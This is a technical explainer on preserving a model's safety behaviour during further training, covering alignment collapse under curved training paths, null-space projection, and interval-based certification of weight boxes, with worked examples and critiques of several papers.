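The theorem does not rule out every limit on distance either. Suppose we can prove that no output changes by more than K, called a Lipschitz constant, per unit of movement in the weights. Then keeping the movement below 0.1/K keeps every output within 0.1 of its old value. In the example K is 1,000, so the limit is a distance of 0.0001. But that limit also stops the new example's output from rising by more than 0.1, when the trainer wanted it to rise by 1. A limit small enough to protect the old behaviour may therefore also prevent the new learning.

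### How a harmless direction can become harmful

Restricting weight changes to directions that don't affect safety, rather than limiting their size, may not be enough. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that training which starts in a harmless direction can curve into a harmful one.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how training that starts in a harmless direction can still damage safety. Let the safety loss be 50b², so that only b matters for safety, and let the new task's loss be a + ab. Training starts at a = 0 and b = 0, where changing b has no effect on the task loss, so the first step only lowers a. Once a is negative, raising b lowers the task loss, so training begins to raise b. After a short training time t, a is about −t and b is about t²/2, so the safety loss is about 12.5t⁴. It is 0.02 at t = 0.2 and about 0.3 at t = 0.4.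 Each doubling of the training time multiplies the safety loss by roughly 16, so the damage can look like a sudden collapse from outside.

For a real network, Springer and colleagues describe the sensitive directions with the Fisher information matrix, F. If the weights move by a small amount Δ, the log-probability of the desired safe answers falls on average by about ½ΔᵀFΔ. Their *Alignment Instability Condition* has three parts:

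- A few directions account for nearly all of the sensitivity in F.
- The gradient g of the new task is almost perpendicular to those directions at the start, with a component of at most ε.
- The vector Hg has a component of at least γ in the sensitive directions, after weighting by F. (This γ is unrelated to the overlap above.) H is the matrix of second derivatives of the new task's loss, so Hg describes how the path bends.

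They prove that, under this condition, the weighted movement in the sensitive directions is at least γt²/2 − εt, minus an error of order t³. From this and the formula for the safety loss, they conclude that the loss grows at least as fast as t⁴ early in training.

The proof assumes that the starting model is perfect at the safety skill and that training follows a smooth path of infinitely small steps. Springer and colleagues say the first assumption can be weakened. A more serious problem is that their formula for the safety loss has an error of order ‖Δ‖³. The weights initially move a distance proportional to t, so this error can be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. The fourth-power law therefore needs a further argument that the cubic error cancels. The toy model does not have this problem because its safety loss is exactly quadratic.

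Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment inevitable under their condition, but they did not measure γ in any language model because doing so requires too much computation. They instead tested related predictions on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They estimated F from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominated. They then computed an overlap score for each fine-tuning run, which measures how strongly the run moved the weights in sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, the score mostly separated damaging datasets from mild ones, although it missed one damaging selection of Alpaca examples. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness.

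The overlap score also can't show that curvature was responsible, because it depends only on where the weights ended up, and they could have reached the same place by moving in a sensitive direction from the first step. Some results also suggest that fine-tuning doesn't inevitably make a model less safe. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama's harmfulness score was 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or school mathematics.

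Springer and colleagues' theorem describes training without any projection, though they present it as a reason why defences based on projection give only temporary protection. In the toy model, if the trainer deletes the b part of every step, b stays at 0 and the safety loss never rises.

Projection onto fixed directions can still fail if the sensitive directions change as the model moves. Suppose the safety loss is 50(b − a²)² instead. At the start, only b matters, as before. A trainer who fixes b at 0 and lets a fall to −0.4 follows the rule, yet the safety loss rises to 1.28. To stay safe, the trainer would have had to change b along with a. Springer and colleagues accept that projections could work if the trainer kept updating them to follow the sensitive directions, and SPF does recompute its directions whenever it finds a conflict.

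Recomputing the safety gradient at every step can prevent almost all of the rise in safety loss if the steps are small enough. Let β be a limit on how quickly the gradient of the safety loss can change as the weights move. Zhang and colleagues show that if every step has length s and is exactly perpendicular to the current safety gradient, each step raises the safety loss by at most ½βs². A path of total length D takes D/s steps, so the total rise is at most ½βsD. Halving the step length over the same distance halves this limit.

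This is close to a guarantee for every dataset, since a trainer can cap the length and number of steps whatever the data contain. But SPF as tested does not meet the assumptions. It removes only the main directions of one example's gradient, so its steps are not exactly perpendicular to the gradient of the average safety loss. The experiments also used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update separately, which can stop a step from being perpendicular. Calculating a number from the bound would also require proving a value for β over the whole region that training might visit.

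### The case with an exact guarantee

There is a way to choose directions that leaves the model's behaviour on stored inputs exactly unchanged, however far the weights move. A typical layer of a network multiplies a list of numbers h, its feature vector, by a weight matrix W. Suppose the trainer runs the old model on each stored input and records every feature vector that enters every layer. The rule is that each layer's change must satisfy

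ΔW·h = 0 for every recorded h.

In the first layer, (W + ΔW)h = Wh + 0 = Wh, so the layer's output on every stored input is unchanged. The second layer therefore receives the same feature vectors that the trainer recorded for it, and its output is unchanged too. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the network's final outputs on the stored inputs cannot change. This holds for any step length or curvature, provided every other parameter stays fixed.

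The permitted changes form the *null space* of the recorded features. They are an invariant region, in the previous section's terms, if the distribution P contains only the stored inputs and the starting model is safe on them. To project an update onto this region, the trainer only has to remove from each row of ΔW the part that lies in the span of the recorded vectors. Springer and colleagues cite two 2025 papers that use null-space restrictions in safety training, *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* and *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*.

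The more varied the recorded features are, the less freedom the update has. If W has m rows and n columns, and the recorded vectors span r dimensions, each row of ΔW can still move in n − r directions, which gives m(n − r) free directions in total. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with r = 1,000, about 12.7 million of the 16.8 million directions remain free. With r = 4,096, none remain and the layer cannot change.

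A language model can reach that limit quickly, because every token in a stored text has its own feature vector in each layer. If each text has 50 tokens and all the vectors are independent, 82 texts are enough to freeze the layer. Real features may vary very little in some directions. A trainer could allow weight changes in those directions, but this would only approximately preserve the outputs on the stored texts.

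The stored texts must also include the old model's replies. If the trainer stores only a harmful request, the probabilities for the first token of the reply stay the same, but those for later tokens can change because they depend on text that the trainer has not stored. Storing the request with the old model's full refusal preserves the probability of that refusal. If the model always picks its most likely token, it will then give the same refusal as before.

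The rule gives no protection for any other input. A new input's feature vector usually has some part outside the span of the recorded ones, and the rule doesn't limit how ΔW acts on that part. Consider the two-parameter classifier from the previous section, which starts at (2, 1), and suppose the trainer has stored only the input (1, −1). The rule then permits any change that adds the same amount to both parameters. Subtracting 3 from each gives (−1, −2), which still gives (1, −1) a score of 1. But the classifier now rejects both (1, 0) and (0, 1), which it had to keep accepting. In a language model, the unstored input could be a rewording of a stored harmful request.

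## How can every model in a region be checked at once?

Even a tiny box of weights contains infinitely many models, so nobody can certify it by running them one at a time. The usual method is to take an input and compute a range for each output value that is certain to contain the result from every model in the box. If even the worst values in those ranges are acceptable, every model in the box is safe on that input.

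The exact range was easy to find for the two-parameter classifier because each weight is multiplied only by a fixed input. In a network with hidden layers, later weights multiply numbers that earlier weights produced, and the exact answer can be very hard to compute. Wurm (2026) proves in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that deciding exactly whether every model in a box is safe can be as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has no real solution. The result covers networks with ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and holds even for one fixed input and very narrow boxes. The proof requires the network to use some weights in two places; convolutional layers also reuse weights. Wurm leaves open the case in which the network uses each weight once.

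Practical methods are therefore *sound* but not exact. They never certify a box that contains an unsafe model, but they may fail to certify a box whose models are all safe.

### From weight ranges to output ranges

Interval bound propagation runs the network's arithmetic on ranges instead of single numbers. The sum of two ranges runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. Their product runs from the lowest to the highest of the four products of their ends.

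Computers are much faster at multiplying whole matrices than at comparing four products for every weight. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore use a formula that Rump published in 1999. It describes each range by its centre and its radius, so that 2.7 to 3.3 becomes 3 ± 0.3. If a matrix A has centres A_μ and radii A_r, and B has centres B_μ and radii B_r, then every possible product AB lies within

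A_μB_μ ± ( |A_μ|B_r + A_r|B_μ| + A_rB_r ),

where the bars replace each entry by its absolute value. To see why, write A as A_μ + E and B as B_μ + F, where no entry of E or F exceeds its radius. Multiplying out gives A_μB_μ plus the three terms A_μF, EB_μ and EF, and the formula adds up the largest size that each can have.

The formula needs four matrix products where the ordinary calculation needs one, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say it takes no more computation than four ordinary runs of the network. Its ranges can be slightly wider than those from the four-product rule. When two positive ranges are multiplied, the result is at most 1.5 times as wide.

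An activation function follows each matrix product. If the function never decreases, as with ReLU, the program applies it to the two ends of the range. For a function that dips before it rises, such as GELU, the program must also check the lowest point.

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units, two outputs and no biases, and each of its eight weights may move by up to 0.1. The stored input is (2, 1).

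| Quantity | Current weights | Current value | Range over the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit | 1, 1 | 3 | 2.7 to 3.3 |
| Second hidden unit, before ReLU | 1, −2 | 0 | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| Second hidden unit, after ReLU | | 0 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Output for the right class | 1, 1 | 3 | 2.34 to 3.96 |
| Output for the wrong class | 0.5, 1 | 1.5 | 0.99 to 2.31 |

For the right class, the hidden units enter as 3 ± 0.3 and 0.15 ± 0.15. The output's centre is 3 + 0.15 = 3.15, and its radius is 0.45 + 0.315 + 0.045 = 0.81.

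Soundness can be shown layer by layer, starting from the input, which is exact. If the ranges entering a layer contain the true values for every model in the box, then the ranges leaving it do too, because each arithmetic rule covers every combination of values. The final output ranges therefore contain the true outputs of every model in the box.

### From output ranges to a certificate

A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The worst case for a stored example is therefore the lowest possible logit for the right class and the highest possible logit for every other class. In the table these are 2.34 and 2.31. The right class still has the higher logit, so every model in the box classifies this input correctly.

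The same worst-case logits also bound the loss. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* proves this for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. With two classes, the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap between the right logit and the wrong one. The current gap of 1.5 gives a loss of 0.20. The worst-case gap of 0.03 gives a loss of 0.68, so no model in the box has a loss above 0.68 on this example.

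To certify a safety property, the program repeats this for every example in a held-out sample and averages the bounds. If 950 of 1,000 examples pass the worst-case test, every model in the box gets at least 95% of that sample right. A bound for the distribution P must also allow for sampling error.

Averaging also makes the guarantee somewhat pessimistic, because each example may have a different worst model. Suppose one model in the box fails the first of two examples, another fails the second, and none fails both. Every model then gets at least one example right, but the calculation guarantees only 0% accuracy on the pair.

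Researchers first applied interval methods to ranges of inputs, to show that small changes to an image could not alter a network's classification of it. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) extended these methods to ranges of weights. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, and the paper's procedure computes a lower bound on the probability that a network drawn from that distribution is safe. It draws a set of weights, puts a box around it, and keeps the box if interval propagation proves that every set of weights inside is safe. After many draws, it adds up the probability of the kept boxes to get the lower bound. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) adds a way to collect boxes of unsafe weights, which gives an upper bound on the same probability.

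Low-precision arithmetic and faults in memory chips also change weights, and *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) gives an early formal treatment of robustness to such changes. The requirements for a safe update differ slightly from those in the Bayesian work, because the box must contain the current model but the inputs can stay fixed, which removes one source of uncertainty.

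Wicker and colleagues certified a safety probability above 0.9 for more than half of 100 test images of handwritten digits, using a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. They allowed each pixel to change by 0.001 for networks with two hidden layers, compared with 0.025 for networks with one, which suggests that the ranges were already widening quickly with depth.

### Why the ranges become so wide

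Some of the width comes from real differences between the models in the box. If an input of 1 is multiplied by ten weights in turn, each between 0.9 and 1.1, the output can be anything from 0.35 to 2.59. With 50 weights, it can be anything from 0.005 to 117. Interval propagation gives exactly these ranges, and models at the corners of the box reach both ends, so a better proof method could not narrow them. Only a smaller box could. To keep the output between 0.9 and 1.1 with 50 weights, each weight can move only about 0.0019 from 1.

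The rest of the width comes from a flaw in interval arithmetic, usually called the *dependence problem*. The method doesn't track when two quantities come from the same source. If z lies between 0.9 and 1.1, then z − z is always 0, but subtracting the ranges gives −0.2 to 0.2, as if the two copies of z could take different values.

The small network above has this problem. Its right logit is lowest when the first hidden unit is 2.7, and its wrong logit is highest when the same unit is 3.3, but no model gives the unit both values on the same input. The smallest actual gap for any model in the box is 0.75, far more than the lower bound of 0.03 from the separate ranges.

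In this case, subtracting the two rows of output weights before multiplying easily fixes the problem. The first hidden unit then contributes to the gap with a weight between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a weight between −0.2 and 0.2. The smallest gap is exactly 0.3 × 2.7 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.75. Wicker and colleagues recommend this step and describe the improvement as slight, but here it is large. With separate ranges and the four-product rule, the proof works only if each weight moves by less than about 0.108. Subtracting first extends the proof to the true limit of 0.2, which gives a certified box with about 130 times the volume.

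Hidden layers are harder to repair. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs, each uncertain by ±r, and weights of size 0.03 with random signs. Even if those weights are fixed, the range for each output has a radius of 1,000 × 0.03 × r = 30r. Any single output can reach its limit if every input shifts in the direction set by the sign of its weight. But the signs differ between outputs, so no single set of inputs takes all the outputs to their limits together. Interval propagation still treats that combination as possible and carries it into the next layer, where the radius can grow thirtyfold again. Five such layers multiply the radius by about 24 million, unless the activations limit the growth. By contrast, a random shift of the inputs typically changes each output of a layer by about 0.95r.

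Uncertainty in an early layer is especially damaging to the bounds because it passes through every later layer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds loosen as networks become deeper and wider, and that early layers may be allowed almost no change.

A certificate can therefore fail either because the box contains an unsafe model or because the ranges are too loose to rule one out. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows how loose the ranges can be, using a toy network whose inputs vary while its weights stay fixed. Interval propagation gives an output range of −56 to 32, but the true range, found with an exact solver, is −33.0 to 18.89.

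### Tighter bounds for the same box

A program can tighten the bounds by cutting the box into smaller boxes and checking each one, because the false combinations matter less when every range is short. But halving the range of every weight produces 256 boxes for a network with eight weights and 2^1,000,000 for one with a million, so the program can split the ranges of only a few important weights.

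Another way is to record how each quantity depends on earlier ones, at least approximately, with linear bounds. The difficulty is the product of a weight w and an activation z, which isn't linear when both vary. Wicker and colleagues handle it with McCormick's inequalities. Let w_L and z_L be the lowest values that w and z can take. Since (w − w_L)(z − z_L) cannot be negative, multiplying out gives

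wz ≥ w_L·z + z_L·w − w_L·z_L.

A similar argument gives an upper bound. If w lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and z between 2.7 and 3.3, the inequality becomes wz ≥ 0.9z + 2.7w − 2.43. If the network later subtracts z from wz, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 2.43 − 3.3 = −0.87. The linear bound gives −0.33, the true minimum, because its 0.9z term partly cancels the subtracted z.

Wicker and colleagues compared the two methods on a Bayesian neural network that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Linear bounds raised the proved probability of safety from 97.4% to 98.0% for one property and from 97.0% to 98.7% for another. They took about five times as long, at 723 seconds instead of 136 for the first property. The gains may be larger in deeper networks, because this one had only one hidden layer, so false combinations had little chance to build up.

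More recent methods, based on an algorithm called CROWN, work backwards from the output. They write the quantity of interest, such as the gap between two logits, as a linear function of the last hidden layer. They then replace that layer with linear bounds in terms of the layer before it, and repeat this until they reach the input. The subtraction that repaired the small network is the first step of this process. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one such tool, describes the resulting bounds as much tighter than those from interval propagation.

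That comparison concerns ranges of inputs with fixed weights. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends CROWN to networks whose weights and biases are ranges, and gives explicit formulas for the output bounds. The improvement may be smaller in this setting because the coefficients of the linear functions are now ranges too. The method has to enclose them in intervals at each layer, which still loses some of the dependence between weights.

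### A ball instead of a box

A proved Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the output changes per unit of movement in the weights, can certify a region without propagating ranges. Suppose the current model has a safety margin m, so its output stays safe if it changes by less than m. Every model whose weights are less than m/L from the current weights is then safe, and these models form a ball.

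Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, applies this to a controller that must avoid obstacles. The margin m is the smallest distance to any obstacle over a fixed list of scenarios, and L limits how far the path can shift when the weights change. An update can then be checked by measuring how far the weights have moved, without running the controller.

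Finding L is the hard part, because it must hold throughout the ball and a network's sensitivity depends on its weights. In the chain of ten weights, suppose every weight starts at 1 and the output must stay above 0.5, so m = 0.5. Within a distance R of the start, no weight exceeds 1 + R, so √10 × (1 + R)⁹ is a valid Lipschitz constant. It is about 7.5 when R = 0.1, which certifies a radius of 0.067, but about 1,600 when R = 1, which certifies a radius of only 0.0003. The developer has to choose R first, and can then certify the smaller of R and m/L.

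For large networks, a proved constant may be so high that the ball is too small to be useful. The constant can instead be estimated from samples, but then the ball isn't proved safe. Scrivens's test on the language model GPT-2 used an estimate, so its guarantee holds only if that estimate is high enough.

### Choosing a shape for many weights

A box cannot represent a limit on one weight that depends on another. The two-parameter classifier is safe whenever θ₁ > θ₂ > 0, so both parameters could increase a long way together. But any box that contains both the starting point (2, 1) and the safe point (10.1, 9.9) also contains (2, 9.9), which is unsafe.

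A *zonotope* can include both points. It is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding a list of directions, each multiplied by any number from −1 to 1. For example, the zonotope with centre (6, 5) and directions (4.5, 4.5) and (0.4, −0.4) contains both (2, 1) and (10.1, 9.9). Every model in it is safe, because θ₁ − θ₂ is at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and θ₂ is at least 5 − 4.5 − 0.4 = 0.1.

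Zonotopes also reduce the dependence problem when a program uses them to track uncertainty through a network. If z is 1 + 0.1e, with e between −1 and 1, then z − z is 0 because both copies contain the same e. Products are still difficult because multiplying two uncertain quantities creates a term such as 0.03·e₁e₂, which the program has to replace with a new, independent source of uncertainty, so the list of sources keeps growing. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mention zonotopes as a possible shape for the region, but they develop their method for boxes.

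| For d weights | Box | Zonotope with k directions | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers to store | 2d | (k + 1)d | d + 1 |
| Proof of safety | Interval or linear bounds | Bounds that also track the k directions | A margin and a Lipschitz constant |
| Projection | Move each weight to its nearest limit | Solve an optimisation problem in k unknowns | Shorten the update to length m/L |
| Main restriction | No trade-offs between weights | Flat if k is less than d | The same limit in every direction |

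For a model with eight billion weights, a zonotope that isn't flat needs at least eight billion directions. Directions that each change a single weight take little memory to store, so a developer could add a few slanted directions to an ordinary box. Projecting onto the resulting zonotope would still be harder than projecting onto a box.

Whether a ball or a box allows more updates depends on how the score's sensitivity is spread across the weights. Suppose a score adds up a million weights, each multiplied by an input, and may fall by at most m. If every input is 1, a box can let each weight move by m/1,000,000, while a ball can have a radius of m/1,000. The corners of the box lie on the surface of the ball, so the ball allows every update that the box allows, and it also lets one weight move 1,000 times as far if the others stay fixed. If instead one input is 1 and the rest are 0, the ball's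 radius is m, while the box can let the one relevant weight move by m and leave the others unrestricted.

Balls are a poor fit for updates that change many weights slightly. Scrivens notes that if each of d weights changes at random by about σ, the update has length about σ√d. Changing a million weights by 0.001 each therefore moves the model a distance of 1. A ball around the original model needs a radius of at least 1 to include this update, even if most of those weights hardly affect safety.

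A compromise is to give each weight its own sensitivity. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) proves that, for one specially built network, the output changes by at most Σ c_q|Δ_q|, where Δ_q is the change in weight q and c_q is its sensitivity, which lies between 0 and 2. Every update that keeps this sum below m is safe, whether it changes a few weights or many. For an ordinary trained network, someone would first have to prove that such a bound holds, and it could be as loose as one based on a single Lipschitz constant.

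## How is a region found that leaves room to learn?

The region that contains only the trained model needs no search, but it leaves no room to learn. Interval bound propagation can certify a larger box once someone proposes one. Proposing a good box is harder, because a network with a million weights needs a lower and an upper limit for each, two million in all, and widening the range of one weight usually leaves less room for the others.

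Wołczyk and colleagues start with a box that is far too large and shrink it until an accuracy guarantee holds. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest box that meets the guarantee. They found that the largest box is often not the most useful one, so much of their method is about choosing which weights can change the most.

### Shrinking a large box

InterContiNet, an algorithm by Wołczyk and colleagues, handles each task in two phases. It first trains the weights in the usual way, keeping them inside the previous task's box. It then holds the trained weights fixed as centres, gives each one the largest radius that fits in the previous box, and reduces the radii by gradient descent on the worst-case loss. The first task has no previous box, so the experimenter chooses the starting radius, which was 1 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

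If this continued indefinitely, every radius would shrink towards zero, because a smaller box never has a higher worst-case loss. The program therefore stops once the worst-case accuracy passes a chosen fraction of the model's ordinary accuracy. In one run on FashionMNIST, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task. With the fraction set at 95%, the guaranteed accuracy was 0.95 × 95.3%, or about 90.5%.

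The program accepts the first box that passes, and its loss function has no term for size, so another box with the same guarantee may be much larger. The program also estimates the worst-case accuracy from the last few batches of training data. A strict certificate would need one more pass over all the data.

Starting from a huge box also causes numerical problems. In a layer with 400 inputs, weights typically have a magnitude of around 0.05, so a radius of 1 lets almost every weight change sign, and the worst-case loss can start out very large. Wołczyk and colleagues chose step sizes for the radii that ranged from 1,000 in one MNIST experiment to 10⁻²⁰ in one CIFAR-10 experiment. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attribute this to loose interval bounds. They also report that InterContiNet's box tended to collapse in their tests, leaving little room for later tasks. Wołczyk and colleagues saw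 no complete collapse in theirs, but the two teams used different networks.

Both teams split an image set into pairs of classes and train on one pair after another. They test the result in three settings:

- *Task-incremental*: the tester tells the network which pair an image comes from, and the network chooses between two classes.
- *Domain-incremental*: the network answers the same two-way question for every pair, such as whether a digit is odd or even, without knowing the pair.
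- *Class-incremental*: the network chooses among all the classes, again without knowing the pair.

Wołczyk and colleagues measured the accuracies in the table over five runs. Each is the average over all five pairs after training on the last one. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) trains the new network to reproduce the old network's outputs on the new images but, like EWC, gives no guarantee.

| Method | MNIST, task | MNIST, domain | MNIST, class | CIFAR-10, task | CIFAR-10, domain | CIFAR-10, class |
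|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 97.0% | 76.9% | 18.9% | 67.3% | 70.3% | 11.8% |
| LwF | 97.0% | 82.8% | 49.4% | 93.0% | 77.0% | 13.9% |
| InterContiNet | 98.9% | 77.8% | 40.7% | 72.6% | 69.5% | 19.1% |
| Training on all pairs at once | 99.7% | 99.0% | 98.5% | 93.1% | 90.5% | 82.7% |

InterContiNet matched or beat EWC almost everywhere, so its guarantee did not reduce performance much compared with a penalty of the same general kind. But it did worse than LwF in four of the six columns, and every method was far from the last row in the class-incremental setting.

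The guarantee on CIFAR-10 was also very weak. Wołczyk and colleagues set the fraction at 10%, so a network with 90% accuracy on its first pair of classes was guaranteed only 9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. They had to use AlexNet, an older design, because most newer image networks contain batch normalisation. This layer rescales activations using running averages of the training data, and nobody can bound averages that depend on future data. Freezing the averages after the first task might solve this, but they left that for later work.

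### Searching in a smaller space

In *HINT*, Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues (2024) argue that InterContiNet is hard to train because it has to manage intervals in many dimensions. They give each task a short list of numbers, called an embedding, with a range for each number. A second network, the *hypernetwork*, converts an embedding into all the weights of the classifier. Interval propagation through the hypernetwork converts the box of embeddings defined by these ranges into a box of weights. The program therefore chooses a range for each number in the embedding instead of a radius for each weight.

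The half-widths of an embedding's M ranges always add up to a fixed number γ, so the ranges cannot all collapse to zero width. To get a single network for all tasks, Krukowski and colleagues set every half-width to γ/M and keep every centre within γ/M of zero. Every task's box then contains the zero embedding, so the boxes always overlap. The hypernetwork can generate one classifier from the overlap, and the developer can then discard the hypernetwork.

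When the network was given the task, HINT was more accurate than InterContiNet, with 90.9% against 72.6% on CIFAR-10 and 79.2% against 42.0% on 20 tasks from CIFAR-100. The gain was smaller with a single classifier for all tasks, at 74.0% against 69.5% on domain-incremental CIFAR-10. With a single classifier on CIFAR-100 split into five tasks of 20 classes, accuracy was only about 15%. Forcing the boxes to overlap evidently doesn't ensure that the models in the overlap are accurate.

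HINT also weakens the proof. Learning a new task changes the hypernetwork, so the old embeddings then produce different weights. A penalty discourages this but doesn't prevent it. Krukowski and colleagues say the guarantee holds only while the penalty is effective, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call the method "not strictly sound" for this reason.

The CIFAR results have a further weakness. When training convolutional networks, Krukowski and colleagues did not propagate intervals through the classifier. They ran it twice, once with every weight at its lower limit and once with every weight at its upper limit, and took the range between the two outputs. This range can be too narrow. Suppose a score is w₁ − w₂ and both weights lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The score is 0 in both runs, but other models in the box can give any score from −0.2 to 0.2. Krukowski and colleagues prove that the shortcut's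 range always lies inside the range from full interval propagation, but a safety proof needs a range that contains every output the models in the box can produce.

*InTAct* (2025) puts the intervals on the network's activations instead of its weights, which avoids propagating weight intervals through the whole network. It protects the layer's behaviour only where activations stay within the ranges recorded on earlier tasks, so its guarantee differs from one that covers every model in a box of weights.

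### Growing a box under a constraint

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues state the search as an optimisation problem. Let α be the list of lower and upper limits, T(α) the box they define, and |T(α)| its size. Let B(α) be the upper bound that interval propagation gives, for every model in the box, on the average safety score over a sample of examples. The problem is to

maximise |T(α)| subject to B(α) ≤ δ.

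Because interval propagation is sound but not exact, this problem can exclude some safe boxes.

Gradient methods work best without a hard constraint, so the next step is to build the constraint into the function itself. The standard way is a Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier λ ≥ 0:

L(α, λ) = |T(α)| + λ(δ − B(α)).

The program searches for the α that makes L largest when λ is chosen to minimize L. If B(α) is above δ, the bracket is negative and a large enough λ makes L arbitrarily low, so that box is ruled out. If B(α) is at most δ, the lowest value of L is the size of the box, reached at λ = 0. The largest safe box therefore solves the combined problem.

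The program alternates two updates, with step sizes η_d and η_p:

λ ← max(0, λ + η_d(B(α) − δ))

α ← α + η_p(∇|T(α)| − λ∇B(α))

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the limits. If the bound is above the threshold, λ rises, and the second update puts more weight on reducing the bound. If it is below the threshold, λ falls and the box grows faster. After each round, the program moves back any limit that has passed the trained weight, so the box always contains the trained model.

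In the preprint by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, submitted to the IEEE SaTML 2026 conference, both updates have the opposite signs. Those signs would be correct for the equivalent problem of minimising −|T(α)| + λ(B(α) − δ). Applied to L as written above, they would shrink the box and raise λ while the constraint was satisfied.

The two-parameter classifier shows what the method computes. Take boxes centred on (2, 1), with half-widths a₁ and a₂, and require every classifier in the box to give each of the three old inputs a score of at least 0.2. The most demanding input is (1, −1), whose lowest score in the box is (2 − a₁) − (1 + a₂). The constraint is therefore a₁ + a₂ ≤ 0.8. With the logarithm of the area as the measure of size, and leaving out a constant,

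L = log a₁ + log a₂ + λ(0.8 − a₁ − a₂).

At the solution, the derivatives with respect to a₁ and a₂ are zero, so 1/a₁ = 1/a₂ = λ. This gives a₁ = a₂ = 0.4 and λ = 2.5. The region is again the box [1.6, 2.4] × [0.6, 1.4].

If the gradient program starts with a small box and λ = 0, λ stays at 0 until a₁ + a₂ exceeds 0.8, so the box must grow beyond the limit before anything pushes it back. The box may still be slightly too large when the program stops.

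Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore check the finished box again and base the certificate on that check. The optimiser can be approximate, because a bad run can only produce a box that fails the check or has a weaker certificate.

### A smooth substitute for accuracy

The updates need a gradient, but the gradient of accuracy is zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change in the limits usually leaves the number of correct answers the same. During the search, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead use *soft accuracy*, the average probability that the model gives to the right class. Soft accuracy changes smoothly with the logits, and interval propagation bounds it in the same way as it bounds the loss.

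A guarantee on soft accuracy can be misleading, because soft accuracy can be higher than real accuracy. Suppose that in a two-class task, a model gives the right class a probability of 0.49 on a fifth of the examples and 1 on the rest. Its soft accuracy is about 90%, but it gets only 80% of the examples right. The final check therefore uses real accuracy.

Anisimov and colleagues, who apply the same method to reinforcement learning, choose a substitute that does imply the real property. In each state where some action is unsafe, they add up the probabilities of the safe actions. Suppose there are k safe actions but the most likely action is unsafe. No safe action is more likely than that one, so the safe actions together have a probability of at most k/(k + 1). If their total probability exceeds this limit, the most likely action must be safe. In a grid world with four moves, three of them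 safe, the limit is 75%.

This substitute condition is stricter than the safety property. A policy whose most likely action is always safe can still fail the condition if its action probabilities are too evenly spread, and the procedure then returns no region. Lowering the softmax temperature sharpens the probabilities and brings the condition closer to the safety property.

### Why the largest box may not be the most useful

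The example above used boxes centred on the trained model, as Anisimov and colleagues do. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues set the lower and upper limits separately, which lets a box extend further on one side. In the two-parameter classifier, this means that no largest safe box exists. The box [1.6, M] × [0.6, 1.4] is safe for any M, and its area is 0.8(M − 1.6), so the optimiser can always increase the area by raising M.

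None of that extra area helps with the new tasks considered so far, such as accepting (−1, 2), which need θ₂ to be large compared with θ₁. The box has to contain (2, 1), so the lower limit of θ₁ cannot exceed 2. The upper limit of θ₂ must be below that lower limit, so θ₂ stays below 2.

In neural networks, a box can also grow without limit in some directions. For example, in a fully connected network, the weight on a corner pixel that is blank in every stored image always multiplies zero, so the bound doesn't limit it. The optimiser can then appear to make steady progress by widening that weight's range indefinitely.

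Even when every weight matters, maximising volume gives the most room to the weights that matter least. Suppose the bound rises by c_i for each unit of half-width given to weight i, and the total rise may be at most m. For d weights, the Lagrangian calculation above gives

a_i = m / (d·c_i).

In the largest box, a weight with 100 times the effect on the old behaviour can move only one hundredth as far. This is sensible if later tasks need other weights, but related tasks are likely to need the same ones, and then the box can block most of the learning.

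Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found this in practice when they saved the box at intervals during one search and used each saved box to train on a second task. The box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but boxes from early in the search gave the best performance on the second task. They suggest that the optimiser goes on to widen the ranges of weights that have little influence on the output, while the decisive weights still have almost no room to change. The formula also suggests this, but it assumes that the bound rises in proportion to each half-width, which is only roughly true of a real network.

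### Keeping several boxes

Because the best box may come early, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues stop the search before it converges and save boxes along the way, each with its own certificate. In the MNIST experiments they ran 200 steps and saved a box every 20 steps, for a total of ten. For CIFAR-10 they saved one every two steps, for a total of 100.

During later training, the program must choose a box to project onto. It can choose the box nearest to the proposed weights, or it can project those weights onto every box and keep the result with the lowest loss on the current batch. The second method is closer to what the trainer wants but requires an extra evaluation for each box.

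The guarantee still holds with several boxes. Every box contains the trained model, so together they form one connected region, whose guarantee is the weakest of their certificates. But the combined region usually isn't convex, so averaging two models from it is not guaranteed to be safe, as it would be within a single box.

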